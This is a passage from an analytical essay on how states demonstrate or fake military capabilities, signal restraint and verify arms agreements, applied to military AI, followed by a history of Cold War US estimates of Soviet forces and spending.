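For the 1955 Aviation Day parade, the Soviet air force arranged a flyover of its few M-4 bombers so that it appeared to have many more. The United States staged a more elaborate deception in the 1980s. Mahnken describes the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of four tests in which an interceptor was supposed to hit an incoming missile. The organisers planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that a near miss would look like a hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for this to work. For the fourth test, in June 1984, the organisers removed the explosive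 but illuminated the target to make it easier for the interceptor's sensors to detect. The interceptor hit, and officials announced a success.

The deception was first meant to keep accurate information from the Soviets, and later to make them waste money. Soviet leaders took American missile defence seriously, but they were also reacting to President Reagan's public commitment to it and to a general respect for American technology, so the test's own effect is unclear. The Pentagon ended the deception partly because exposure would have damaged the belief in American technological superiority on which it relied.

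Rivals discount demonstrations because they know states can fake them. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival has a working system. A state with the system would give a convincing demonstration 90 percent of the time, and a state without it could fake one 60 percent of the time. Seeing a convincing demonstration should then raise the government's estimate only to 60 percent. If fakes succeeded just 10 percent of the time, the estimate should rise to 90 percent.

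AI demonstrations are easy to fake. A film of a drone finding its target doesn't show whether a person was steering, how many earlier attempts failed, or whether engineers had trained the software on that field. An honest state, meanwhile, has trouble showing real capabilities, because good software may not look impressive. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and antennae on deck, while superior American ships looked weak because they kept their missiles in the hull.

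### Which AI capabilities survive being shown?

An exploit, a way of using a software flaw to break into a system, is the hardest AI product to reveal because the victim may need to change only a few lines of code and distribute the update to block it. The AI that finds such flaws is easier to show. A state could have it search widely used commercial software, report the flaws, and publish the results after the makers had fixed them. A rival would see how skilled the AI was without learning which flaws it had found in the rival's own networks.

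A drone swarm flown in an exercise would lose less of its value. A rival could film it and start work on jammers and interceptors, but those take time to build, and the owner could change the swarm's software in the meantime. Mahnken mentions a smaller, real demonstration disclosed by the US Navy, in which one crewed Growler, an electronic warfare jet, controlled two uncrewed ones. Observers learned that this was possible, but not how well the control link would survive an enemy's jamming. Their uncertainty helps protect the system but also limits what the demonstration proved.

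Sonar is closer to the Cold War case. Passive sonar listens for submarines without sending out sound. In *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, Sanchez (2026) finds that AI can improve how its data is processed, but calls the gains evolutionary. If quieter submarines remain slow to build, a navy could hint that it has such software without losing much, but its rival couldn't easily tell a real improvement from a boast.

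The public release of a general model is the most convincing demonstration of capability, because outsiders can choose their own tests. Release doesn't make the model less useful, since its general ability doesn't depend on a flaw that a rival can patch. But it does help the rival, which gets the capability directly if the weights are published and can train its own model on the outputs even if it only has paid access. The developer may also be holding back a better model.

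A company can demonstrate a capability to rival states without its government intending it to. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman skill at the board game Go. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes research reporting that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Signals of restraint

A state that convinces its rivals of its strength may frighten them into attacking before it grows stronger. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting ability to get its way against all of them. They call a policy of keeping that promise "restraint".

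Sunk costs work badly as a signal of good intentions. Suppose the United States would lose 10 in a preventive war started by a rival, and dominating its rivals would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would give up 8 to prove its good intentions and avoid the war. But an aggressive government would give up 8 even more readily, since it would avoid the war and gain the 50 later, so the rival learns nothing from the sacrifice. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

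Tying hands can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 50. Even an aggressive government would then keep its word, so the rival wouldn't need to know which kind it faced. But a penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state would have little need for foreign goodwill. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A sincere government may also change its mind or lose an election, which they call the type shift problem.

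They consider reducible costs more promising. For example, the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. But the chips might be worth little compared with dominance, and an aggressive United States might take them back by force.

Measures meant to reassure rivals can also alarm them. Patell and Guest suggest stricter congressional oversight of AI-derived weapons in special access programmes, the Pentagon's most secret projects, but warn that this could reveal to rivals that such weapons are coming. They are more hopeful when rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States would abuse it, because a modest signal might then be enough to prevent an attack.

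One of the strongest commitments the United States could make to a rival is a foreclosure guarantee, which would make it impossible for the United States to dominate that rival, for instance by building only AI systems that couldn't or wouldn't help with domination. The rival would have to believe that every system it knew about had this limit and that no others existed. To rule out hidden systems, it would need access to places the United States had not chosen to show.

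## Why do states refuse inspections that could reassure their rivals?

States seldom let a rival's inspectors choose where to look, even when a visit would settle a dangerous doubt. They seldom agree to limit their arms at all. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The usual explanation is that each side expects the other to cheat in secret. Yet a state can remove that fear by allowing inspections, and an agreement would save both sides the cost of an arms race, so an honest state seems to have every reason to let inspectors in.

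Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse inspections because inspectors learn more than they came to check. Inspectors who confirm that a base contains no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off, and they built a model to show when it rules out a deal.

### Who moves when

The model has two states, a verifier and a prover, and only the prover can arm. An extended version, in which both states can arm and inspect, gives similar results. In each period the verifier either takes a costly action, which ends the game, or offers a division of whatever is in dispute. The costly action could be war, sanctions, air strikes or an arms build-up. If the verifier makes an offer, the prover decides whether to admit monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the division. Rejection also leads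 to conflict. A prover that accepts then decides whether to spend money on arming.

An attempt to arm may succeed within the period. The verifier learns of a success at once, because a newly strong state wants better terms. If the attempt hasn't succeeded yet, the verifier detects it with some probability, which is higher when the prover has allowed monitoring. The model has no false alarms.

Monitoring also changes how each side can expect to fare in a war. Inspections may show the verifier where to aim, which improves its prospects at the prover's expense. A prover without a deal therefore refuses inspections even when everyone knows it is arming. As Coe and Vaynman point out, it is then protecting its position in a war, not concealing its arming.

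### A deal without inspections

In a deal, the prover refrains from arming and the verifier gives it a better division in return. If the verifier catches the prover cheating, both go back to what they would have done without a deal. When the verifier has only satellites, spies and other national technical means, a deal is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ(*W* − *V*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
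|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight on the next period compared with this one | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds | 0.05 |
| *k* | Cost of the attempt | 0.05 |
| τ | Chance that the verifier detects an attempt that has not succeeded | To be found |
| *S* | What the two states together save by making the deal | 1 |
| *W* | What conflict would be worth to the prover once it had armed | 18 |
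| *V* | What the prover gets if the deal collapses before it has armed | 6 |

The states are dividing something worth 1 per period, or 20 over the whole future. The right side of the condition is the prover's expected gain from cheating for one period, and the left side is its expected loss. *S* is the largest reward the verifier can offer for good behaviour. The verifier can withdraw this reward only if it learns of the cheating, either because the attempt succeeds or because the verifier detects a failed attempt.

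With these numbers, the right side is −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 12, or 0.52, and the left side is 0.0475 + 0.9025τ. The verifier therefore needs a detection rate of at least 0.4725 ÷ 0.9025, or about 0.52, which is a slightly better than even chance of catching each attempt.

The result is sensitive to how fast the prover can arm. If the chance of success per period rises from 0.05 to 0.07, the verifier needs to detect 77 percent of attempts. At 0.10, even certain detection is not enough, because the prover is too likely to finish before the verifier can respond. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases by assuming that little arming can happen in one period. This assumption is reasonable for battleships but less safe for AI, since a state that already has a capable civilian model and enough chips might deploy a military version before its rival could react.

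### How access can give away too much

Inspections raise the detection rate. If they revealed nothing else, Coe and Vaynman show, a deal would always be possible, and the monitoring would not even have to be perfect. Because inspections do reveal other things, a deal has to meet two conditions. One is the inequality above, using the higher detection rate and allowing for the possibility that the verifier will punish cheating by attacking with what its inspectors have learned. The other is

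1 + δ*A* − *k* + δ[λ*W* + (1 − λ)*V*] ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − δ)

Here *A* is what conflict would be worth to the verifier after its inspectors had been inside. The right side is the total value of what the states are dividing, 20 in the example. The left side adds what the verifier could get by attacking to what the prover could get by expelling the inspectors and then arming. The 1 is the value of the current period, which they divide before either can break away. If the left side is larger, no division keeps both states in the deal.

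In the example, conflict is worth 13 to a verifier that has carried out no inspections. The condition holds only while *A* is below about 13.45. Inspections can therefore improve the verifier's prospects in a conflict by about 3 percent before it would rather fight than keep its word.

Suppose satellites and spies would catch 30 percent of attempts, which is too few, and each extra percentage point of detection is worth 0.01 to the verifier in a conflict, at the prover's expense. Any detection rate between about 54 and 75 percent then supports a deal. The minimum is above 52 percent because the access leaves the prover worse off if the deal fails. Now suppose each point is worth 0.03. The verifier needs to catch 57 percent of attempts, but the prover can't safely allow more than 45 percent, so no inspection scheme works, even though both states would be better off with a deal.

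A refusal is therefore weak evidence of guilt. Coe and Vaynman, for example, argue that Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s to protect Saddam Hussein from a coup.

### Battleships, aircraft and missiles

The naval powers limited large warships by treaty in 1922 and 1930 without providing for inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Spies were not enough to monitor these forces, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers and conscription could expand an army quickly.

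Inspection was feasible, since Allied officials had supervised German disarmament closely after the First World War and both Britain and France thought the supervision had worked. But Britain would not accept inspection at home, because it would have revealed that British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that exposing the "bareness of the cupboard" might lead France to stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

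American and Soviet officials understood the trade-off early in the Cold War. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but expose more American secrets. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept the inspections either. In 1972 the two countries limited missile launchers in the SALT I agreement, which had no inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit reconnaissance satellites for making this possible. The satellites could photograph silos but not the missiles inside, so the agreement counted silos and submarines.

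The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that states can sometimes ease the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. The missiles it banned were small and mobile, so satellites could not track them, and the United States at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". It retreated when officials considered what Soviet inspectors might learn in American factories. The final treaty let each side monitor the exits of one of the other's missile factories. At the Soviet plant, an X-ray scanner distinguished the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by measuring part of each missile inside its canister. The Soviets later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than agreed.

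Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about what they had to protect. In 1986 Marshal Akhromeev, the head of the general staff, objected that inspectors in Europe would discover how disorganised Soviet divisions were. The Politburo's political members overruled him because they had concluded that the army was mostly protecting itself from embarrassment.

These cases fit the model well, but they don't isolate the trade-off from other motives. The Soviet Union also disliked the 1964 freeze because it was behind in missiles. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would have considered unsafe for itself, expecting Moscow to refuse and look bad. The rivalries that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but nobody can say how much of it better inspections would have prevented.

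### Which technologies resist inspection

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why states manage to limit some technologies but not others, when nearly all have civilian uses. They use two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, judging by its physical form, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. When distinguishability is low, a verifier has to look more closely. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, a close look exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

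They apply these measures to 24 technologies. Some changed over time, which gives 29 episodes.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes, such as long-range rockets after 1970. States reached agreements with various kinds of monitoring. | 16 episodes, such as warships and aircraft. States mostly relied on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
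| **Military use hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, such as nuclear and chemical technology. Where states agreed, they often accepted intrusive inspections of a narrow target. | 5 episodes, such as cyber weapons and drones after 2006. States reached almost no agreements. |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Nuclear technology is outside it because a reactor is fairly isolated from the rest of a country's forces, so inspectors can examine it closely without learning much about the army. Space technology entered the dead zone in the 1970s. A spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also sabotage it, and by then satellites served ordinary military operations and commerce as well as nuclear forces. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list. The United States insisted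 the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this.

*Dual Use Deception* attributes SALT I less to satellites than Coe and Vaynman do, and more to the separation of missiles from space rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviets launched spacecraft and missiles from similar pads, often on the same boosters. By the end of the decade, only the missiles were in silos. Satellites and this separation probably both helped. This matters for AI because a state can sometimes make its own forces easier to verify by keeping military and civilian work apart.

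The evidence for the dead zone itself is thin. Only five episodes fall in it, and in one of them states did reach an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, but it has no verification system. Another is motor vehicles, where Vaynman and Volpe record no agreement but also no serious attempt at one, and governments may have had little interest in banning trucks.

### Where military AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, but their prediction is more convincing for some parts of military AI than for others.

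Military and civilian model weights look alike from outside, and the same general model may serve both a bank and an air force. The nearest precedent is cyber weapons, which resemble the tools companies use to test their own security. American and Russian delegations discussed a ban on cyber weapons in 1996, but states have still not agreed to one. Weights are also riskier to open to inspection than a battleship, because an inspector who obtains them has obtained the capability itself.

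Training clusters, the large groups of chips on which developers train models, are a mixed case. Vaynman and Volpe left computers out of their main study because computers are not weapons, but they note that semiconductors and high-performance computers would both score low on distinguishability and high on integration. Those scores fairly describe the work a cluster does, but the cluster itself is a large industrial site that draws a lot of power, and a rival can find it without being invited. Verifying capability is also less demanding here than verifying a ban on military use, because a verifier can count every chip regardless of its current use. The count gives an upper limit on the computing power a rival could bring to a war, but the verifier would need access to learn how much of it the army already uses.

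Until the mid-2000s, drones were almost exclusively military, and exporting countries agreed to restrict sales of the larger ones. Vaynman and Volpe date the change to 2006, when the US Federal Aviation Administration issued its first commercial drone licence. Cheap civilian models then multiplied, and by 2012 the main export agreement covered only 7 percent of drone systems. The change was less tidy than a single date implies, since the most advanced drones remained recognisably military. A rival can still count those at airfields, but it has much less hope of counting small drones that a civilian factory could supply, or of learning from a drone's body how well its software works.

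### Three inspections or seven

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that better monitoring technology could make an AI agreement harder to reach. He begins with the negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements, not seismological ones, about how much doubt a government could accept when every visit was also a chance to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

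Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which treats "adequate" verification as a political settlement. The limits of instruments can be measured, but governments still have to decide how much risk to accept, which gives a treaty's opponents room to object. During the debate over the nuclear test ban, nobody knew how practical it would be for a state to muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents assumed the conditions most favourable to cheating and called any remaining possibility of it unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard such a test would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

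Daley applies this to AI by imagining an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation. A joint secretariat would check records of chip use. Even sparse records might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, especially if an AI system combined them with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements. The rival could also store the records and analyse them again years later with better AI. Each state would fear this and restrict what it handed over. The gaps would leave doubt about compliance, which domestic critics would use to demand stricter checks. Those checks would require more access and revive the fear of spying.

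This feedback loop is plausible, but better analysis doesn't always strengthen it. In the numerical example, the deal failed because each point of detection gave the verifier too much military advantage. A tool that improved detection and spying equally would leave the ratio of military advantage to detection unchanged, and the prover could provide the same reassurance while granting less access. The loop strengthens if spying improves faster than detection, or if the prover can't tell how much its rival can infer and assumes the worst. The second possibility is more worrying for AI, because even the owner of a new model may not know everything the model could be used to infer from old data.

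Daley adds that his example holds only if both governments want early warning of each other's progress more than they want to surprise each other. If one of them believes that a short lead in AI would become permanent, it has no reason to join.

### Separating the signal from the secret

Optimists reply that technology can let a verifier learn what it needs to know and nothing more. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, takes this possibility seriously, though she is fairly pessimistic overall. Any improvement in what states can observe from outside helps, because it requires no extra disclosure under the agreement. Where a verifier needs access, Vaynman looks for "demonstrable control" over what it collects. The states might agree on a camera's resolution, switch a sensor on only at set times, or use an information barrier, a device that takes a sensitive measurement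 and displays only the agreed result. Zero-knowledge methods use mathematics for the same purpose.

The prover must also be able to confirm that the instrument does only this, so the verifier must explain how it works. The Soviets questioned American experts about the missile scanner for this reason. An AI system that interprets what it collects is much harder to explain than the scanner's fixed X-ray beam, and its owner may want to keep its methods secret.

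Daley wants the same property, which he calls filterability, across a whole agreement, so that the prover can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but no one has shown that this would work against a hostile state. He also suggests that the two sides jointly test possible cheating methods before they negotiate, to make it harder for critics to keep raising the standard. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades. Daley expects such measures to slow the loop but not end it.

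Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector that would report only whether the inspected state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and to keep everything else it learned from the other side's spies. The United States reportedly used the United Nations inspectors in Iraq for its own intelligence, which will make the next state asked to accept inspections more cautious.

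Domestic politics can matter as much as monitoring technology. *Enemies in Agreement* argues that rivals become more willing to accept intrusive monitoring when upheaval at home makes their intentions uncertain. A state that is sure its rival will cheat won't negotiate. If a change of leadership raises the odds of honest cooperation to about even, negotiating may be worth the risk, provided the monitoring is strict. On this view, American doubts about Gorbachev and Soviet doubts about a weakened Reagan helped produce the 1987 treaty.

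No filter, however well engineered, can protect a secret that the verifier needs to know, as when an agreement requires a state to reveal where its bases are. Capability verification always has this problem to some degree, because its purpose is to find out how strong the prover is. A perfect filter could have hidden the layout of Britain's depots in 1932, but an honest report would still have revealed that they were nearly empty.

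Coe and Vaynman assume that a state has already revealed anything that would help it if known, so inspections can only harm it. That assumption is doubtful for clandestine capabilities, because a state may lose them by proving that it has them. A good filter would let a strong state prove that an AI system works without exposing the method. If strong states routinely used such filters, rivals would start to see refusing inspections as a sign of weakness, and bluffing would become harder.

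## How accurately did the West measure Soviet military strength?

For most of the Cold War the Soviet Union admitted no arms inspectors, kept foreigners out of most of its territory and published a defence budget that few Western experts believed. The United States had to estimate Soviet strength from outside. Many of its estimates and much of the information about actual Soviet strength are now public, so historians can compare the two.

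### Bombers and missiles

Between 1955 and 1957, the National Intelligence Estimates, which were the joint judgements of American agencies, projected a Soviet force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers, and the public became alarmed about a "bomber gap". Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, reports that the Soviets never had more than about 150, plus 50 fitted out as refuelling tankers. He attributes the error to limited information and wrong guesses about what the Soviet military thought it needed. U-2 spy planes photographed the aircraft factories, and by 1958 the bomber gap had disappeared.

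By then Americans were worrying about a "missile gap". In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That December, American analysts estimated that the Soviets might have 100 ICBMs ready by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting of mass-producing missiles. Yet the U.S. Department of State's *National Intelligence Estimate* from 1960 states that analysts could not positively identify a single operational launch site.

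Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, explain that to show the Soviet Union had few missiles, the agencies needed pictures of every place where missiles might be, but the U-2 could cover only a small part of the country. In the meantime, each armed service used its own assumptions in place of the missing evidence. The US Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile threat, gave the highest estimates, and the Army and Navy gave the lowest.

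In August 1960 the first fully successful CORONA reconnaissance satellite brought back more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights combined. A year later, the U.S. Department of State's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, while the Air Force still believed there were about 50. The Soviets had only four, because they had found their first ICBM too cumbersome and were waiting for a better one. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

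Garthoff's figures show that the forecasts missed in both directions.

| Soviet force | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700–800 (forecast in 1955–57) | About 150 |
| Tanker aircraft | 850 by 1959 (forecast in 1954) | About 70 |
| Medium bombers | About 700 by 1958 | More than 1,400 by 1960 |
| ICBM launchers | Up to 500 by mid-1961 (forecast in 1957) | 4 |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers | 250 from mid-1961 (forecast in 1960) | 709 in 1964 |
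| ICBM launchers | 400–700 by mid-1970 (forecast in 1964) | 1,371 |

American planners cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean, and they assumed the Soviets felt the same. Soviet planners worried at least as much about the bombers and missiles that the United States and its allies kept near Soviet borders, so they built more medium-range weapons than the Americans expected.

The last row of the table shows a forecasting problem. By the mid-1960s, satellites gave good counts of existing launchers, but the agencies underestimated future ICBM numbers for six years running. They assumed that Moscow would stop once it had enough missiles to deter an attack. Satellite photographs could not correct that assumption until the Soviets started digging more silos.

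The West found it harder to count Soviet soldiers than missile silos. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that his armed forces had 3,624,000 members, when the American estimate was 4,325,000. The CIA led a review and concluded that he was substantially correct. Analysts had known fairly well how many divisions the Soviet army had, but most divisions held only about half as many soldiers as the analysts had assumed. Khrushchev was lying about his missiles at the time, so the agencies had to check both claims to learn that the one about his army was true.

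### How the CIA priced an army

Missiles and soldiers have no common unit, so the agencies also measured Soviet forces in money. The CIA argued that money could reflect quality as well as quantity, because better things usually cost more. But the Soviet Union published only a single defence figure, which the CIA considered patently false. Changes in that figure could also mislead. According to a NATO (1968) paper, the official Soviet defence budget for that year rose by 15 percent, while Western experts thought actual spending had risen by about half as much.

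NATO described two ways around this. One was to start from the official budget and look for military spending hidden under other headings. The other, which the CIA used, was the building-block method. Analysts first counted troops, weapons, bases and other physical inputs. They then worked out what each would cost in the United States to get a dollar total they could compare with American spending. Next they estimated the cost in rubles, using Soviet prices where they knew them and otherwise converting from dollars with ratios based on goods whose prices they knew in both currencies. Finally, they divided the ruble total by an estimate of gross national product (GNP), the value of everything the country produced in a year, to get the defence burden, or the share of the economy that the military took.

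The estimated burden can change a great deal without any change in the forces. Suppose a country buys 2,000 tanks a year, which would cost $1 million each to build in America, or $2 billion altogether. Analysts believe its factories can make a dollar's worth of tank for half a ruble, so they value the tanks at 1 billion rubles. The rest of its military costs another 1 billion, and its national product is 25 billion, so the burden is 8 percent. Then a defector brings a price list showing that a dollar's worth of tank costs a full ruble. The estimated cost of the tanks doubles to 2 billion rubles, total military spending rises to 3 billion, and the burden rises to 12 percent, although the number of tanks and their dollar cost haven't changed.

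### The 1976 revision

Something very similar happened in May 1976, when the CIA received an unusually large amount of new information and raised its estimate of the Soviet defence burden from about 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent, depending on how broadly it defined defence. Its estimate of spending in 1975 rose from 34 billion rubles to 55–60 billion. A memorandum from the U.S. Department of Defense (1975) had already called 10–20 percent much more likely than the CIA's earlier estimate.

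Noren reports in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* that about 90 percent of the increase came from a new understanding of Soviet prices and costs. The CIA told its readers that the revision did not change its view of the size or capabilities of Soviet forces. The revision also hardly changed the dollar estimates.

The new figures suggested that the Soviet government was more determined than analysts had thought, since it was spending an eighth of its economy on weapons rather than a fourteenth. They also suggested that its arms industry was less efficient, since the same weapons cost more to make, and that expanding its forces would require a greater sacrifice. The revision changed very little for a state trying to judge its rival's present strength. Many people in Washington nevertheless treated it as the discovery of a larger threat, or as proof that the CIA was incompetent. Noren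 regrets that they lost confidence in the spending estimates just as better technical collection was improving the physical counts on which those estimates were based.

The CIA also continued to revise its burden figure. By the late 1980s, using 1982 prices, it put the figure at 14 to 16 percent for every year from 1960 to 1990. The agency had therefore given three different estimates of how heavily defence weighed on the Soviet economy in 1970.

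### American wages for Soviet conscripts

American politicians paid more attention to the dollar comparisons. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* put the dollar cost of Soviet defence in 1974 at 20 percent above American spending. The agency's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* put it at about a third above American spending in 1976.

Part of that lead came from the way the CIA valued soldiers. The Soviet Union drafted young men and paid them very little, while the United States had ended its draft in 1973 and had to pay enough to attract volunteers. The CIA's dollar estimates valued Soviet conscripts at American rates of pay. Suppose a country has 3 million conscripts who cost it the equivalent of $1,000 each a year, or $3 billion in total. If an American soldier costs $10,000, the dollar estimate for the same conscripts is $30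 billion. A 10 percent pay rise for American soldiers would then add $3 billion to the estimate, even if the conscript force had not changed.

The CIA had a reasonable defence of this method, which was that a dollar total estimates what the United States would have to pay to reproduce the Soviet force, and American wages are the right ones for that purpose. The CIA warned that dollar costs did not measure what the Soviets spent, which was why it also made estimates in rubles. But a chart with two lines in dollars looks like a chart of spending, and Noren describes how defence secretaries used such charts to ask Congress for money.

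Pricing both forces in rubles biases the comparison the other way. Each country tends to use a lot of what is cheap at home, so its forces look larger when an analyst values them at the other country's prices. The Soviet Union had plenty of conscripts, while the United States relied more on advanced electronics, which would have been very expensive to make in Soviet factories. In Noren's latest figures, the Soviet effort from 1973 to 1987 was 21 percent larger than the American one in dollars, but only 7 percent larger in rubles.

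The choice of countries to compare could matter as much as the choice of currency. When the CIA included each side's allies, it found that NATO's military programmes cost 15 percent more than the Warsaw Pact's between 1976 and 1986. Garthoff says that some officials resisted publishing such comparisons because they made the Soviet threat look smaller.

### Team B

Missile forecasts in the 1960s had been too low, so critics had good reason to ask whether official estimates understated Soviet strength. In 1976 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, persuaded CIA director George Bush to let rival panels of experts examine the same secret evidence. Two panels studied missile accuracy and air defences. The third and best known, Team B, led by the historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and wrote the CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment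 in Competitive Analysis* (1976).

Team B argued that the official analysts wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It believed they wanted to be able to fight and win such a war, and might expect to be strong enough within ten years to challenge the West directly. It saw no sign that economic difficulties were restraining Soviet nuclear forces.

Garthoff judges that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. Team B expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It predicted a mobile missile defence system that never appeared. It also worried because American intelligence had found no evidence that the Soviets could detect submarines without listening for them. The Soviets might have been hiding such a system, but a search can't reassure anyone if finding nothing is treated as a bad sign.

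The official estimates were too high as well. Every year from 1978 to 1985, even the lowest official forecast of Soviet long-range nuclear warheads exceeded the number deployed. The agencies had also begun to overestimate the accuracy of Soviet missiles, after tests in 1977 and 1978 went better than expected. In 1978 they predicted that a Soviet strike could threaten America's land-based missiles by 1980 or 1981. They recognised the mistake about accuracy in 1983, and then moved the predicted date to the early 1990s. Analysts could use satellites to count Soviet missiles in their silos, but they had to infer the missiles' accuracy from test flights.

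The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends Team B, arguing that it identified real faults in American intelligence, such as rivalry between agencies and the habit of considering each Soviet weapon in isolation. In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, the Senate Intelligence Committee supported outside review in principle and found some of the technical criticisms valid, but complained that the panel on objectives represented only one segment of opinion. The committee declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union.

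### A slowdown that analysts missed

While Team B was writing about a relentless build-up, Soviet spending on new weapons was levelling off. The CIA missed this too. As late as 1981, it concluded in a large study drawing on more than 40 research projects that Soviet military spending would have to keep rising through the 1980s to support all the programmes under way. But analysts cannot tell from a weapon in development how many the factories will build, or when.

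In 1982 CIA analysts re-examined how many weapons the Soviets had bought. They found that procurement had hardly grown since the mid-1970s and that total defence spending had been rising by about 2 percent a year, rather than the 4 to 5 percent they had been reporting. Senior CIA and Pentagon officials resisted the finding, which came during President Reagan's military build-up. After the CIA made it public in 1983, Garthoff says, administration spokesmen stopped mentioning the "spending gap".

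This was a serious failure, but the CIA could correct it because its method started with counting weapons. When the count of new weapons changed, the spending estimate had to change too. An estimate based on the official budget, or on a theory of Soviet intentions, would have been harder to correct.

The analysts still didn't know why procurement had stalled. They suggested production delays, shortages of energy and materials, and perhaps a deliberate decision. A draft paper that the CIA never issued argued that Soviet planners had built the slower growth into their five-year plans.

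### How large was the Soviet economy?

A country with a large economy can build many more weapons if it decides to, so the agencies also wanted to know the size of the Soviet economy. In a 1984 paper, the CIA estimated that Soviet GNP was 55 percent of American GNP in 1983. To compare prices, the agency had bought Soviet goods and asked American manufacturers what similar products would cost.

The choice of currency mattered even more in comparing the two economies than in the military comparisons. For 1955, the CIA calculated that the Soviet economy was 53 percent as large as the American one in dollars, but only 27 percent as large in rubles. It usually quoted an average of the two, in this case 38 percent. The dollar figure roughly compares how well the two countries could produce the Soviet mix of goods, and the ruble figure does the same for the American mix. The average doesn't correspond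 to either country's mix.

Quality was another problem. A Soviet refrigerator might have the same specifications as an American one but break down sooner, and the shop might not have any. The CIA made some adjustments for this and warned that its figures were an upper bound. Charles Wolf, an economist at RAND, argued that the Soviet economy was at most 30 percent as large as the American one. Noren replies that realistic corrections would not lower a ratio of 50 percent to below 40 percent.

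This dispute also affects estimates of the defence burden. Wolf thought the military took nearly 25 percent of Soviet output, while the CIA's range was 11 to 15 percent. If the Soviet economy was 30 percent of the size of the American one instead of 50 percent, the same military spending would take 25 percent of output instead of 15. Wolf and the CIA could therefore have disagreed about the burden even if they agreed on the size of the Soviet military.

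The CIA judged the direction of the Soviet economy better than its size. It reported slowing Soviet growth from the early 1960s, which helped calm fears that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States. By 1982 it was forecasting growth of less than 2 percent a year. Noren calls the agency's growth forecasts remarkably accurate, but he checks them against the CIA's own later estimates of growth, which Wolf thought were too high by at least two percentage points a year. The agency's political forecast was worse. In 1984 it thought there was little chance that the slowdown would lead to widespread unrest or significant liberalisation by 1990.

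### What the Soviets and the reviewers said

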